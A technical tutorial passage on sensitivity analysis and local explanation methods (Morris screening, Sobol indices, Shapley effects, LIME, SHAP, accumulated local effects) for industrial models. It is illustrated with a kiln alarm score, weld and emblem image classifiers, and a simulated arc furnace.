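The simplest measure is the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the slope of the output when only input $i$ changes. In the examined case, the kiln score's derivatives are 0.04 per °C for $T_1$, 0 for $T_2$ and 0.02 per unit for the flow $F$. Because the units differ, it makes sense to multiply each derivative by that input's process standard deviation, which gives 0.4, 0 and 0.1. $T_1$ therefore seems to matter four times as much as $F$, and $T_2$ not at all.

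Derivatives take little computation if the engineer has access to the model's internals. Software can work backwards through the calculation, as it does when training a neural network, and get the derivatives for every input at once. According to Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, this takes no more computation than four to six evaluations of the model, however many inputs it has.

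With a sealed model, the engineer can estimate the slope from a *finite difference*:

$$\frac{f(x + h\,e_i) - f(x)}{h}.$$

Here $h$ is the step size, and $e_i$ indicates that only input $i$ changes. A model with $d$ inputs needs $d + 1$ runs, one for the starting point and one for each input.

A step that is too small can miss a real effect. Suppose the supplier's software rounds the score to two decimal places. Raising $T_1$ by 0.1 °C moves the score from 0.600 to 0.604, but the software still shows 0.60, so the estimated slope is zero. The problem is worse with decision trees, because their output is constant between thresholds and their derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere.

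The result for $T_2$ also depends on the size of the step. The earlier 5 °C cut in $T_2$ gives a slope of zero, like the derivative, but the 10 °C cut that set off the alarm gives −0.04 per °C. Raising $T_2$ by 10 °C also sets off the alarm, with a slope of +0.04 per °C. Averaging the two 10 °C slopes (a *central difference*, normally the more accurate choice) gives zero again.

### Changing one input at a time

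A *one-at-a-time* design dispenses with slopes. The engineer changes one input by a realistic amount, records the change in the output,

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_i', \dots, x_d) - f(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_d),$$

then puts the input back and moves on to the next. This takes $d + 1$ runs, or $2d + 1$ if each input goes both up and down. With more runs, the engineer can also find how far each input has to move before the decision changes:

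| Input changed alone | Score after a rise of 5 | Smallest change that sets off the alarm | In process standard deviations | In sensor-noise standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ | 0.80 | 7.1 °C up | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| $T_2$ | 0.60 | 10 °C up or down | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| $F$ | 0.70 | 20 units up | 4.0 | 40 |

Based on the score's derivative with respect to $T_1$, $T_1$ would have to rise by 10 °C to set off the alarm. The alarm sounds at a rise of 7.1 °C, because above 6 °C the disagreement term also adds to the score. When changes are measured in process standard deviations, $T_2$ is a more likely cause of an alarm than the flow, even though the score's derivative is zero for $T_2$ and nonzero for the flow.

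The design can't detect an *interaction*, where changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Raising $T_1$ by 5 °C adds 0.2 to the score, and lowering $T_2$ by 5 °C adds nothing. Doing both opens a 10 °C gap and adds 0.6, which brings the score to 1.2 and sets off the alarm.

### Covering part of an image or signal

A single pixel or a single reading in a long vibration record rarely matters by itself. Testers therefore cover a whole patch $P$ with some neutral value $b$ and record the drop in the output:

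$$f(x) - f(x_{P \leftarrow b}).$$

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16, so this takes 197 runs. Overlapping patches give a finer map but need more runs.

The result can depend on which neutral value replaces the covered input. A model may classify a black square on a photograph of a weld as a hole burnt through the metal. For the kiln alarm, a natural choice is each reading's average, say 200 °C for the thermocouples and 50 for the flow. Covering $T_2$ then raises the score from 0.6 to 1.0. Covering $T_1$ leaves it at 0.6, because the first term lowers the score by 0.4 and the disagreement term raises it by the same amount. An engineer who relied on this test would conclude that $T_1$ has no effect on the alarm, even though it has the largest derivative of the three inputs.

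Covering one patch at a time also misses duplicated evidence. If a crack crosses two patches and either half is enough for the model to reject the part, the model still rejects it when one half is covered. One remedy is to cover many combinations of patches and work out how much of the output's variance each patch accounts for. *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos* (Bahr, Poßner and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which this approach outperformed RISE and Grad-CAM, two established ways of finding important image regions.

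### The geometric argument against one-at-a-time designs

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, made a geometric case against changing one input at a time. Rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible combinations of $d$ inputs fill a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Start at the centre and move one input by up to ½ in either direction. Every point this reaches is within ½ of the centre, so it lies inside the ball that just touches the cube's faces. The ball's share of the cube's volume is

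$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\;\Gamma(d/2 + 1)},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. For ten inputs, $\Gamma(6) = 5! = 120$, and the share is $\pi^5/(1024 \times 120)$, or about 0.25%. For two inputs it is 79%, and for three 52%. As American Scientist's *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* explains, the space that the ball leaves empty is in the corners. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 of them, and each is about 1.58 from the centre, more than three times as far as the nearest face.

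Even 0.25% overstates the design's coverage. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) point out in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that the design's points don't fill the ball, because they all lie on a "hypercross" of lines through the centre.

The argument is right about combinations of inputs, but the figure overstates the advantage of the alternatives. A thousand random points in a ten-dimensional cube also leave nearly all of it far from any point. They do change several inputs together, which can reveal interactions. Sampling the whole cube also assumes that every corner is equally relevant, though a real plant may never operate near most of them. If the kiln's thermocouples each range from 180 to 220 °C, their readings differ by 40 °C at some corners.

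Changing one input at a time is defensible for a linear model because, as Saltelli and colleagues note, the model's derivative is the same everywhere and measuring it once is enough. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers and could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than a tenth of them, yet 34% used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. The method also works for a model that only adds up a separate effect for each input, even if those effects are curved, provided the engineer tries enough values of each input.

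Changing one input at a time is also reasonable when the question concerns only a single change. The kiln's specification requires knowing what happens if $T_1$ reads up to 4 °C high or low, and varying $T_1$ alone shows this for the starting readings used in the test. Before drawing broader conclusions, the engineer can change a few pairs of inputs together and check whether each combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. For the kiln, one extra run with $T_1$ at 215 and $T_2$ at 205 would show that it doesn't.

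### Morris screening

Morris's method repeats the one-at-a-time design from many starting points. The tester divides each input's range into levels, picks a random point on the resulting grid, and changes the inputs one after another, each from where the last change left off. One such path gives an *elementary effect* for every input:

$$E_i = \frac{f(x + \Delta e_i) - f(x)}{\Delta}.$$

After $r$ paths, the tester calculates the average size of each input's effect and the standard deviation of the signed effects:

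$$\mu_i^* = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \bigl|E_i^{(k)}\bigr|, \qquad \sigma_i = \text{standard deviation of } E_i^{(1)}, \dots, E_i^{(r)}.$$

The method takes $r(d+1)$ runs, which *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes as manageable even for models with many parameters. According to *The Uranie platform* (2018), $r$ is usually between 5 and 10. Ten paths for the kiln would take 40 runs.

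Suppose the thermocouples range from 180 to 220 °C and the flow from 40 to 60. Each input has four levels and moves in steps of two-thirds of its range. The effects are changes in the score, not divided by $\Delta$. Their averages over every possible starting point are as follows.

| Input | Average signed effect | Average size of effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ | 1.07 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
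| $T_2$ | 0 | 1.70 | 1.98 |
| $F$ | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |

The method detects the effect of $T_2$, which the derivative missed. Raising $T_2$ widens the gap between the thermocouples from some starting points and narrows it from others, so the signed effects cancel. This is why testers average the sizes of the effects. The zero standard deviation for $F$ means its effect is the same everywhere. A large standard deviation means that an input has a non-linear effect, interacts with another input, or both, and the method doesn't distinguish between these cases.

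Changing each input by the same fraction of its range makes the effects comparable. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) advises normalising elementary effects before ranking inputs with different units.

The large step is the method's main weakness. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the method can miss effects much narrower than the step. In the kiln example, each thermocouple moves by 26.7 °C at a time, so the results do not show that the alarm tolerates a 6 °C gap. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) calls the method semi-quantitative and says it is typically used for screening, which means finding inputs the analyst can safely drop.

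*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) screens the inputs of a model of a river that may overflow a dyke protecting industrial facilities. Varying eight inputs along five paths took 45 runs and showed that the river's length, width and upstream level had no influence on either the overflow or the cost of the dyke. For the overflow, the standard deviations of the effects were much smaller than the average effects, which indicated that the model was close to linear. A more computationally demanding analysis then gave nearly the same answer as a linear fit.

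### Sobol indices

Sobol indices split the variance of the output into shares. The *first-order index* of input $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

To read the formula, fix $X_i$ at some value and average the output $Y$ over all the other inputs. Then see how much that average varies as $X_i$ takes different values. The *total index* adds every interaction in which input $i$ takes part:

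$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for all the inputs except $i$. If the inputs are independent, a total index well above the first-order index means that the input acts largely through interactions, and a total index of zero means that it has no effect.

A common sampling method needs $n(d+2)$ runs, where $n$ is the size of the initial sample and $d$ is the number of inputs. Iooss and Lemaître say that estimating the sensitivity index of a single input with an error of 10% can require 10,000 runs. For a model with 12 inputs, *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) gives a minimum of 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as Morris screening needs. That is a serious obstacle for a physical simulation that takes an hour per run, but a trained model that responds in a millisecond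 can complete them in 14 seconds.

When the model is slow to run, the analyst can calculate the indices on a surrogate, a faster approximation of the model. Iooss and Lemaître fitted a surrogate for the dyke's cost to 100 runs of the model. The surrogate's indices were all within 17% of those calculated from 70 million runs.

Averaged derivatives offer another shortcut. If the inputs are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, Kucherenko and Iooss give the bound

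$$S_{T_i} \le \frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \nu_i = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!2}\right].$$

With the kiln ranges used for Morris screening, the bound for the flow is 1.7%, close to its true total index of 1.4%. The bound for $T_2$ is above 100%, so it is uninformative. A small bound can confirm that an input hardly matters, but a large bound doesn't prove that the input matters.

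Sobol indices don't show how much the output varies. Multiplying the kiln score by 1,000 would not change any index, so a report should also give the output's variance. The indices are also averages over the whole range of inputs, so they can't explain why the alarm sounded at 3 o'clock.

### What correlated sensors do to the indices

The standard interpretation of Sobol indices assumes that the inputs are independent. The indices come from writing the model as a sum of terms, one for each input, each pair of inputs, and so on. When the inputs are independent, this decomposition is unique and the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output. When they are dependent, the decomposition is no longer unique. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) explain in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* that an index is then no longer a percentage of explained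 variance.

The kiln's thermocouples have a correlation of 0.96. The table compares the score's indices under that correlation with the indices for independent readings, assuming normal distributions with averages of 200 °C and 50 units:

| Input | First-order, independent | Total, independent | First-order, correlated | Total, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ | 40% | 80% | 94% | 8% |
| $T_2$ | 18% | 59% | 86% | 0.4% |
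| $F$ | 1% | 1% | 6% | 6% |

The independent columns contain valid shares, but they ignore the correlation between the kiln's thermocouples. With independent sampling, the thermocouple readings differ by more than 6 °C in 67% of samples, compared with 3.4% under the real correlation. The disagreement term therefore dominates the variance when it should account for less than 0.5% of it.

The correlated columns describe the kiln correctly, but their indices can't be read as shares of the output variance. The first-order indices add up to 186%, and those of $T_1$ and $T_2$ are far larger than their total indices, neither of which is possible with independent inputs. *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* (2018) notes that the full set of indices still sums to one, but some may be negative. Here the interaction index for the thermocouples is −86%.

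Both numbers for $T_2$ are still meaningful. An engineer who knows only $T_2$ can predict much of the score because $T_2$ indicates roughly what $T_1$ must be, which explains the 86%. Once $T_1$ and $F$ are known, $T_2$ adds almost nothing, which explains the 0.4%. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, distinguish "full" indices, which include an input's dependence on the others, from "independent" ones, which exclude it. The usual first-order index is a full index, and the usual total index is an independent one.

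*Shapley effects* restore shares that are never negative and sum to 100%. An input's share is the increase in explained variance from adding that input, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs. The kiln's shares are 51% for $T_1$, 43% for $T_2$ and 6% for the flow. However, $T_2$ would still get 43% if the disagreement term were deleted and the score ignored $T_2$ completely. Monteiro and colleagues list as a limitation that an input with no effect on the output can receive a positive share.

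For the kiln, it is better to vary the temperature, the flow and each thermocouple's own noise, which are the independent causes behind the readings. The temperature then accounts for 90% of the score's variance, the flow for 6%, the noise in $T_1$ for about 4%, and disagreement between the instruments for 0.4%. The engineer has to know what makes the readings vary together, which is often easier for a kiln than for business records.

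Operators may care more about the alarm than about the score. Monteiro and colleagues describe sensitivity indices for such threshold events, replacing $Y$ with a variable that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. If the event has probability $p$, the variance to divide among the inputs is $p(1-p)$. Rare events need many model runs. The kiln alarm sounds for about 0.8% of normal readings, and random sampling would take about 12,000 runs to estimate even that probability to within 10%. Neither these indices nor those for the score replace a deliberate search for the worst combination of inputs.

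### Polynomial chaos on weld and emblem images

In image inspection, the tester can vary the conditions of the photograph instead of the individual pixels. Bahr and colleagues, two of whom work at BMW, did this for two classifiers using *generalized polynomial chaos*. Despite the name, the method is a form of curve fitting. It approximates the output as a sum of polynomials in the perturbation variables $\xi$:

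$$f(\xi) \approx \sum_{\alpha} c_\alpha \Psi_\alpha(\xi).$$

The method uses polynomials $\Psi_\alpha$ that are uncorrelated under the distribution of the perturbations, so each term contributes separately to the variance. If two terms of equal scale have coefficients of 3 and 1, the first contributes nine times as much variance as the second. The Sobol indices can be calculated from the coefficients without running the model again. The testers choose the lighting and angles themselves, so they can make these inputs independent, which they couldn't do with the kiln's readings.

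Bahr and colleagues fine-tuned their first classifier, the widely used image network ResNet18, on 26,666 photographs of aluminium welds. They then generated 1,000 altered versions of one image, varying its brightness from 0 to 2 times the original, rotating it up to 30 degrees either way and tilting it up to 20 degrees either way. They chose the combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values of each variable evenly over its distribution. They fitted polynomials up to fourth order (35 coefficients) to the log-odds of the predicted probability, with a relative error of 0.057.

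| Source of variation | Weld classifier | Emblem classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.171 | 0.229 |
| Rotation | 0.110 | 0.368 |
| Tilt | 0.370 | not varied |
| Brightness with rotation | 0.030 | 0.403 |
| Brightness with tilt | 0.162 | not varied |
| Rotation with tilt | 0.096 | not varied |
| All three together | 0.061 | not varied |

Tilt has the most influence on the weld classifier, with a total index of 0.69 including its interactions with other inputs. The paper's text gives brightness and rotation indices of 0.03 each, but in its table 0.03 is the index for the interaction between them. Brightness has a total index of 0.42 and rotation has one of 0.30, so engineers who relied on the text would underestimate the effect of lighting.

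The second classifier checks brand emblems in BMW's vehicle plants. Bahr and colleagues set up a camera with an adjustable light and took 100 real photographs, with the emblem rotated up to 180 degrees either way and the light between 0 and 7,000 lux. Each run required a new photograph, so a method that needed only 100 runs was valuable. The fit was much worse, with a relative error of 0.23. That error is too large to give much weight to the difference between 0.403 for the interaction and 0.368 for rotation alone.

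The ranges probably created some of the interactions. Both ranges include complete darkness, and rotating a black image changes nothing, so the effect of rotation must depend on brightness. A plant with steady lighting and emblems rotated by at most a few degrees could get very different indices from the same classifier. The weld indices also describe only one photograph, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether those indices hold for the rest of the dataset.

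## Explaining one prediction from its neighbourhood

When the kiln alarm sounds at 3 o'clock, the operator wants an explanation of that one output. One kind of explanation gives each input a number, called its *attribution*. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known ways to calculate attributions, both work on a sealed model. For the kiln's examined case (readings of 210, 210 and 60, a score of 0.6, no alarm), both can give the second thermocouple an attribution of exactly zero, even though a drift in that thermocouple would set off the alarm.

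### LIME step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still be close to linear around one input. LIME therefore fits a simple surrogate model around that input and uses the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

The software first generates a few thousand perturbed inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ and runs the model on each. It then gives every sample a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the case $x$:

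$$\pi_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, x^{(k)})^2}{w^2}\right).$$

The *width* $w$ sets how quickly the weight falls. A sample at distance $w$ counts 37% as much as one at the case itself, and a sample at distance $2w$ counts 2% as much. Finally, the software finds the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi_k \Bigl[f(x^{(k)}) - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i\,\bigl(x_i^{(k)} - x_i\bigr)\Bigr]^2.$$

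The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the slope of the fitted model for input $i$. For models with many inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues keep only a few coefficients because people can't make sense of hundreds.

For a photograph, the inputs to the surrogate are patches of similar pixels, each either present or greyed out, and each coefficient shows how much a patch's presence raises the probability of the label. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this method can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because no single patch is responsible. It would also fail to explain an inspection model that reacts to the overall lighting.

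For the kiln, the coefficients can be worked out exactly. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, analyse a version of LIME that draws Gaussian samples centred on the case and leaves out the weights, since most samples are already close. If the inputs vary independently and there are enough samples, the coefficient is

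$$\beta_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f(a),\,a_i\bigr)}{\sigma_i^2} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(a)\right],$$

where $a$ is a random sample and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation used for input $i$. In other words, LIME's coefficient is the model's slope averaged over the samples. (SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients directly, gives the same answer.)

The slope of the kiln score with respect to $T_2$ is −0.10 per °C where $T_1$ reads more than 6 °C above $T_2$, +0.10 where $T_2$ reads more than 6 °C above $T_1$, and zero in between. At the examined case the two thermocouples agree, so samples on either side are equally likely and the average slope is zero. The disagreement term is an even function of the gap, so gaps of +10 and −10 have the same effect, and no straight line can fit it. Distance weights don't change this, because they are the same on both sides.

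### Choosing LIME's settings

*Width.* The kiln's coefficients are the same at any width, but the quality of the fit varies. The table uses the unweighted version, so the standard deviation of the samples replaces the width.

| Standard deviation of samples | Coefficients of $T_1$, $T_2$, $F$ | Variance explained by the fit ($R^2$) | Surrogate's score at the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C, 0.5 units (sensor noise) | 0.04, 0, 0.02 | 91% | 0.60 |
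| 5 °C, 2.5 units | 0.04, 0, 0.02 | 35% | 0.76 |
| 10 °C, 5 units (process) | 0.04, 0, 0.02 | 23% | 1.23 |

In the last row, the surrogate's score at the case is 1.23, so it would sound the alarm where the real alarm is silent. An engineer who saw only the coefficients couldn't tell that anything was wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation even locally, and suggest estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. Estimating the fit requires no further runs of the model.

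LIME's default width is large. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give it as $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$ for $d$ inputs, while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives $0.75\sqrt{d}$. For three inputs, these are 1.5 and 1.3. Because the formulas differ, reporting the number would be safer than writing "default".

*Sampling centre.* Suppose $T_1$ reads 210 and $T_2$ reads 206. Gaussian samples centred on this case, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, give $T_2$ a coefficient of −0.024 per °C, because a gap of more than 6 °C is now much more likely in one direction than the other. If the samples are instead centred on the plant's averages of 200 and 200, the unweighted coefficient goes back to zero. Weights centred on the case would correct only part of this. Garreau and von Luxburg explain that the default version for tabular data draws every input from across the range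 of the training data, rather than around the case, and relies on the weights to make the result local.

*Discretisation.* By default, LIME also divides each input's range into four bins that hold equal numbers of training rows. For each input, the surrogate then uses only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the case, and its output reads like "$T_2$ above 206.7: +0.2". A sample's weight depends on how many of its inputs fall in a different bin from the case's. The explanation is hardly local, because a sample that falls outside the case's bin on every input still has 51% of the full weight with the width that Garreau and von Luxburg give, and 41% with the other width, however many inputs there are.

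In the kiln example, the width can change the sign of a coefficient. The high $T_2$ reading of 210 is as harmless as it could be, because it matches $T_1$. Yet if the samples in each bin follow the readings' normal distributions, default LIME gives $T_2$ a coefficient between 0.2 and 0.25, which suggests that the high reading is pushing the score up. The coefficient is positive because LIME samples the thermocouples independently, so a high $T_2$ usually doesn't match $T_1$. Narrowing the width to about 0.8 brings the coefficient to zero, and narrowing it further makes it negative. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) calls the disappearance of a coefficient the "switch-off phenomenon", and Garreau and von Luxburg prove that it can happen at particular widths.

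Discretised LIME does better on simple models. Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own when the model is linear, and that an input the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. They also show that the explanation depends only on which bins the case falls in. $T_1$ values of 207 and 230 would therefore get identical explanations, whereas 206.6 and 206.8 could get very different ones.

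The usual number of samples is 5,000. When the samples vary only by sensor noise, 3.4% of them have a gap above 6 °C, which is about 170 out of 5,000 but only about three out of 100. A small run could therefore miss the disagreement term or detect it on one side only. Coefficients also vary between runs, and a later section explains how to check for that.

### Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) explains a prediction by comparing it with the model's output for a *reference input*. It divides the difference between the two outputs among the input features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players.

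The players here are the inputs. A *coalition* $S$ is a set of inputs that take their values from the case while the others keep their reference values, and $v(S)$ is the model's output for that mixture. With $M$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change in the output when input $i$ switches from its reference value to its value in the case. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ switch before $i$. The formula therefore averages this change over all possible orders.

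Take the kiln's averages, 200, 200 and 50, as the reference. The score there is 0, so the values have to share out 0.6. The outputs for the eight coalitions are:

| Inputs taken from the case | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| $T_1$ | 0.8 |
| $T_2$ | 0.4 |
| $F$ | 0.2 |
| $T_1$ and $T_2$ | 0.4 |
| $T_1$ and $F$ | 1.0 |
| $T_2$ and $F$ | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.6 |

Switching $T_1$ alone adds 0.4 to the score through the first term and another 0.4 by opening a 10 °C gap between the thermocouples. Switching $T_2$ lowers the score by 0.4 if $T_1$ has already switched, because it closes the gap, and raises it by 0.4 if $T_1$ has not, because it opens one. Averaging over the six possible orders gives the following results.

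| Order | Change due to $T_1$ | Change due to $T_2$ | Change due to $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ before $T_2$ (three orders) | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| $T_2$ before $T_1$ (three orders) | 0 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

The values add up to 0.6, as they should. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that also have two other properties, *missingness* and *consistency*. Missingness means that an input absent from the simplified case gets a value of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input's contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, the input's value can't fall. The proof shows that the division is principled, but it may not answer the question an engineer has.

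Three inputs have 8 coalitions, but 20 have over a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of coalitions. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, does this with the same kind of weighted linear fit as LIME. The coalition weights are different:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M - |S|)}.$$

LIME gives the most weight to samples close to the case, whereas this formula gives the most to coalitions with very few or nearly all of the inputs. With ten inputs, a coalition of one gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

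### Choosing the reference

For a sealed model, one carefully chosen reference can be more informative than the plant's averages. Suppose the operator asks why the alarm is silent now when it sounded yesterday. Yesterday's readings were 210, 200 and 60 because the second thermocouple had failed. With those readings as the reference, the Shapley values are 0, −0.4 and 0. $T_2$ accounts for the whole change, although its Shapley value was zero against the plant's averages. Both answers are correct, but they explain different comparisons, so a report that gives Shapley values without the reference is incomplete.

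Software often averages over many reference rows, known as the *background*. Averaging over a background of normal kiln records would change $T_2$'s value only from 0 to about −0.002, so the near-zero value doesn't depend on using a single reference row. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used a background of 40 training rows and 1,500 coalitions to explain a model with 12 inputs, which took about 2.5 seconds per explanation. Its LIME runs used 5,000 perturbed inputs each.

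The inputs outside the coalition can also be handled in different ways. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with a *conditional* expectation, which averages over the missing readings given the known ones, and then approximate it by treating the inputs as independent. For the kiln, the conditional version gives roughly 0.21 for $T_1$, 0.19 for $T_2$ and 0.20 for the flow. As with the Shapley effects earlier, $T_2$ receives its value because it is correlated with $T_1$, not because of the disagreement term.

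The background can also bring in parts of the model that played no role in the case. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes a model that uses two of its inputs when a switching input is negative and two others when it is positive. A kiln model with separate formulas for heating and cooling would be similar. Even when the kiln is heating, the Shapley values of the two cooling inputs are generally not zero, because some coalitions leave the switch at its background value. Each cooling input's Shapley value is its coefficient, times its difference from its average, times half the probability of cooling.

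Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a failure to describe the prediction locally. That seems right if the engineer wants to know what the model used at that moment. It is less clearly a failure if the engineer wants to know why the output differs from the plant's overall average, since the cooling formula contributes to that average. Taking all the background rows from heating periods removes the problem here. Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, groups cases in which the same inputs matter and measures an input's importance within each group by comparing predictions made with and without it.

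### Effects and contributions

LIME without discretisation reports an *effect*, which is how the output changes when an input changes. SHAP reports a *contribution*, which is an input's share of the difference between this prediction and a reference. For a linear model with coefficients $w_i$ and independent inputs, the relationship is simple:

$$\text{effect} = w_i, \qquad \text{contribution} = w_i\,(x_i - r_i),$$

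where $r_i$ is the reference value, or the average over the background.

Effects and contributions are easy to confuse on the kiln because their numbers are similar. Patel notes that, with discretisation off, a LIME coefficient is a slope per standard deviation of the training data. On that scale, the kiln's effects are 0.4, 0 and 0.1, and its contributions are 0.4, 0 and 0.2. The two figures for $T_1$ match only because $T_1$ is one standard deviation above its average. The flow is two standard deviations above its average, so its contribution is twice its effect. If the flow were at its average of 50, its contribution would be zero, but its effect would still be 0.1.

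Effects are more useful to an engineer deciding which instrument most needs to be accurate, while contributions are more useful for finding out why today's score is higher than usual. Default LIME is somewhere between the two because it uses discretisation, so its coefficients compare the case's bin with the rest of the range.

Neither number measures the effect of a 10 °C drift in $T_2$. At the drift rate of 0.1 °C a day used earlier, an uncalibrated $T_2$ would set off the alarm after 100 days with nothing wrong in the kiln. LIME gives $T_2$ zero because the slopes on either side of the case cancel, and SHAP does so because the changes before and after $T_1$ switches cancel. Amoukou and Brunel make the general point that an input can influence the decision and still have a Shapley value of zero.

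Both methods average positive and negative changes, so both can miss an input whose effects cancel. Their agreement that $T_2$ doesn't matter is therefore no evidence of robustness, and an engineer who relied on it might leave $T_2$ out of the robustness tests. It helps to report the size of the changes as well, as Morris screening does. The coalition table already contains this information, since $T_2$ changed the score by 0.4 in every order. Counterfactual methods, which a later section covers, avoid the averaging by searching for a nearby input that changes the decision.

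### Explanations from recorded neighbours

LIME and SHAP both run the model on combinations of readings that the plant may never produce. An alternative is to use the *nearest neighbours* of the case, the $k$ recorded rows closest to it under some distance. The simplest such method averages the model's gradient over them:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla f\bigl(x^{(j)}\bigr).$$

For a model made of decision trees, the engineer has to use finite differences instead of gradients. Averaging then helps because some of a case's neighbours may be close to a threshold even when the case itself is far from any.

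*Accumulated local effects* (ALE) uses the records to draw a curve for each input. The range of input $i$ is divided at points $z_0 < z_1 < z_2 < \dots$. For every record whose reading falls between two neighbouring points, the engineer runs the model with that reading moved to the lower point and then to the upper one, leaving the record's other readings alone. Averaging these differences within each bin and adding them up from left to right gives

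$$\mathrm{ALE}_i(z_m) = \sum_{b=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n_b} \sum_{j \in \text{bin } b} \Bigl[f\bigl(z_b,\,x_{-i}^{(j)}\bigr) - f\bigl(z_{b-1},\,x_{-i}^{(j)}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $n_b$ is the number of records in bin $b$ and $x_{-i}^{(j)}$ holds the other readings of record $j$. ALE normally uses all the records and describes the model as a whole. Restricting it to the nearest neighbours makes it local.

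Accumulated local effects (ALE) moves each reading only within its bin, so the combinations stay close to ones that occurred. For example, if a recorded hour has readings of 208, 207 and 59 and the bins are 5 °C wide, ALE moves $T_2$ from 205 to 210. The gap between $T_1$ and $T_2$ never exceeds 3 °C, and the score doesn't change. A method that moved $T_2$ across its whole range with $T_1$ fixed at 208 would create gaps of 20 °C or more and measure a large effect.

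Recorded neighbours are realistic, but they show little of what an input does during a fault, because a plant with good instruments has few records of bad readings. The kiln's thermocouples seldom disagree by much in normal operation, so nearly all the rows close to 210 and 210 will have a small gap. Both methods would therefore give $T_2$ an effect of zero too. If one of ten neighbours came from an hour when $T_2$ read 7 °C below $T_1$, the averaged gradient for $T_2$ would be −0.01 per °C, a tenth of the slope during that fault.

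### Testing explanations on a simulated arc furnace

Explanations are hard to test on a real plant because nobody knows the true effect of each input. Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling* by simulating an electric arc furnace, which melts steel. Four of the researchers work at the steelmaker voestalpine, which helped to fund the study.

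The simulation varied six inputs: the arc's power, the rate of oxygen from the lance, the oxygen for post-combustion, and the rates at which carbon, ferromanganese and solids entered the furnace. It also recorded two temperatures and two properties of the slag. The prediction target was the proportion of carbon in the tapped steel. Because the team wrote the simulation in software that can differentiate its own calculations, they could compute the true sensitivity of the carbon content to each input. After they removed numerical outliers, about 10,000 samples remained.

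The team then trained models on 90% of the data and kept 10% for evaluation, repeating this 50 times with a new random split. They kept each simulation run entirely in one part, since samples from the same run resemble each other. Before training, they added Gaussian noise to each input, scaled to its range, but not to the target. The models were a linear regression, a group of four small neural networks, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

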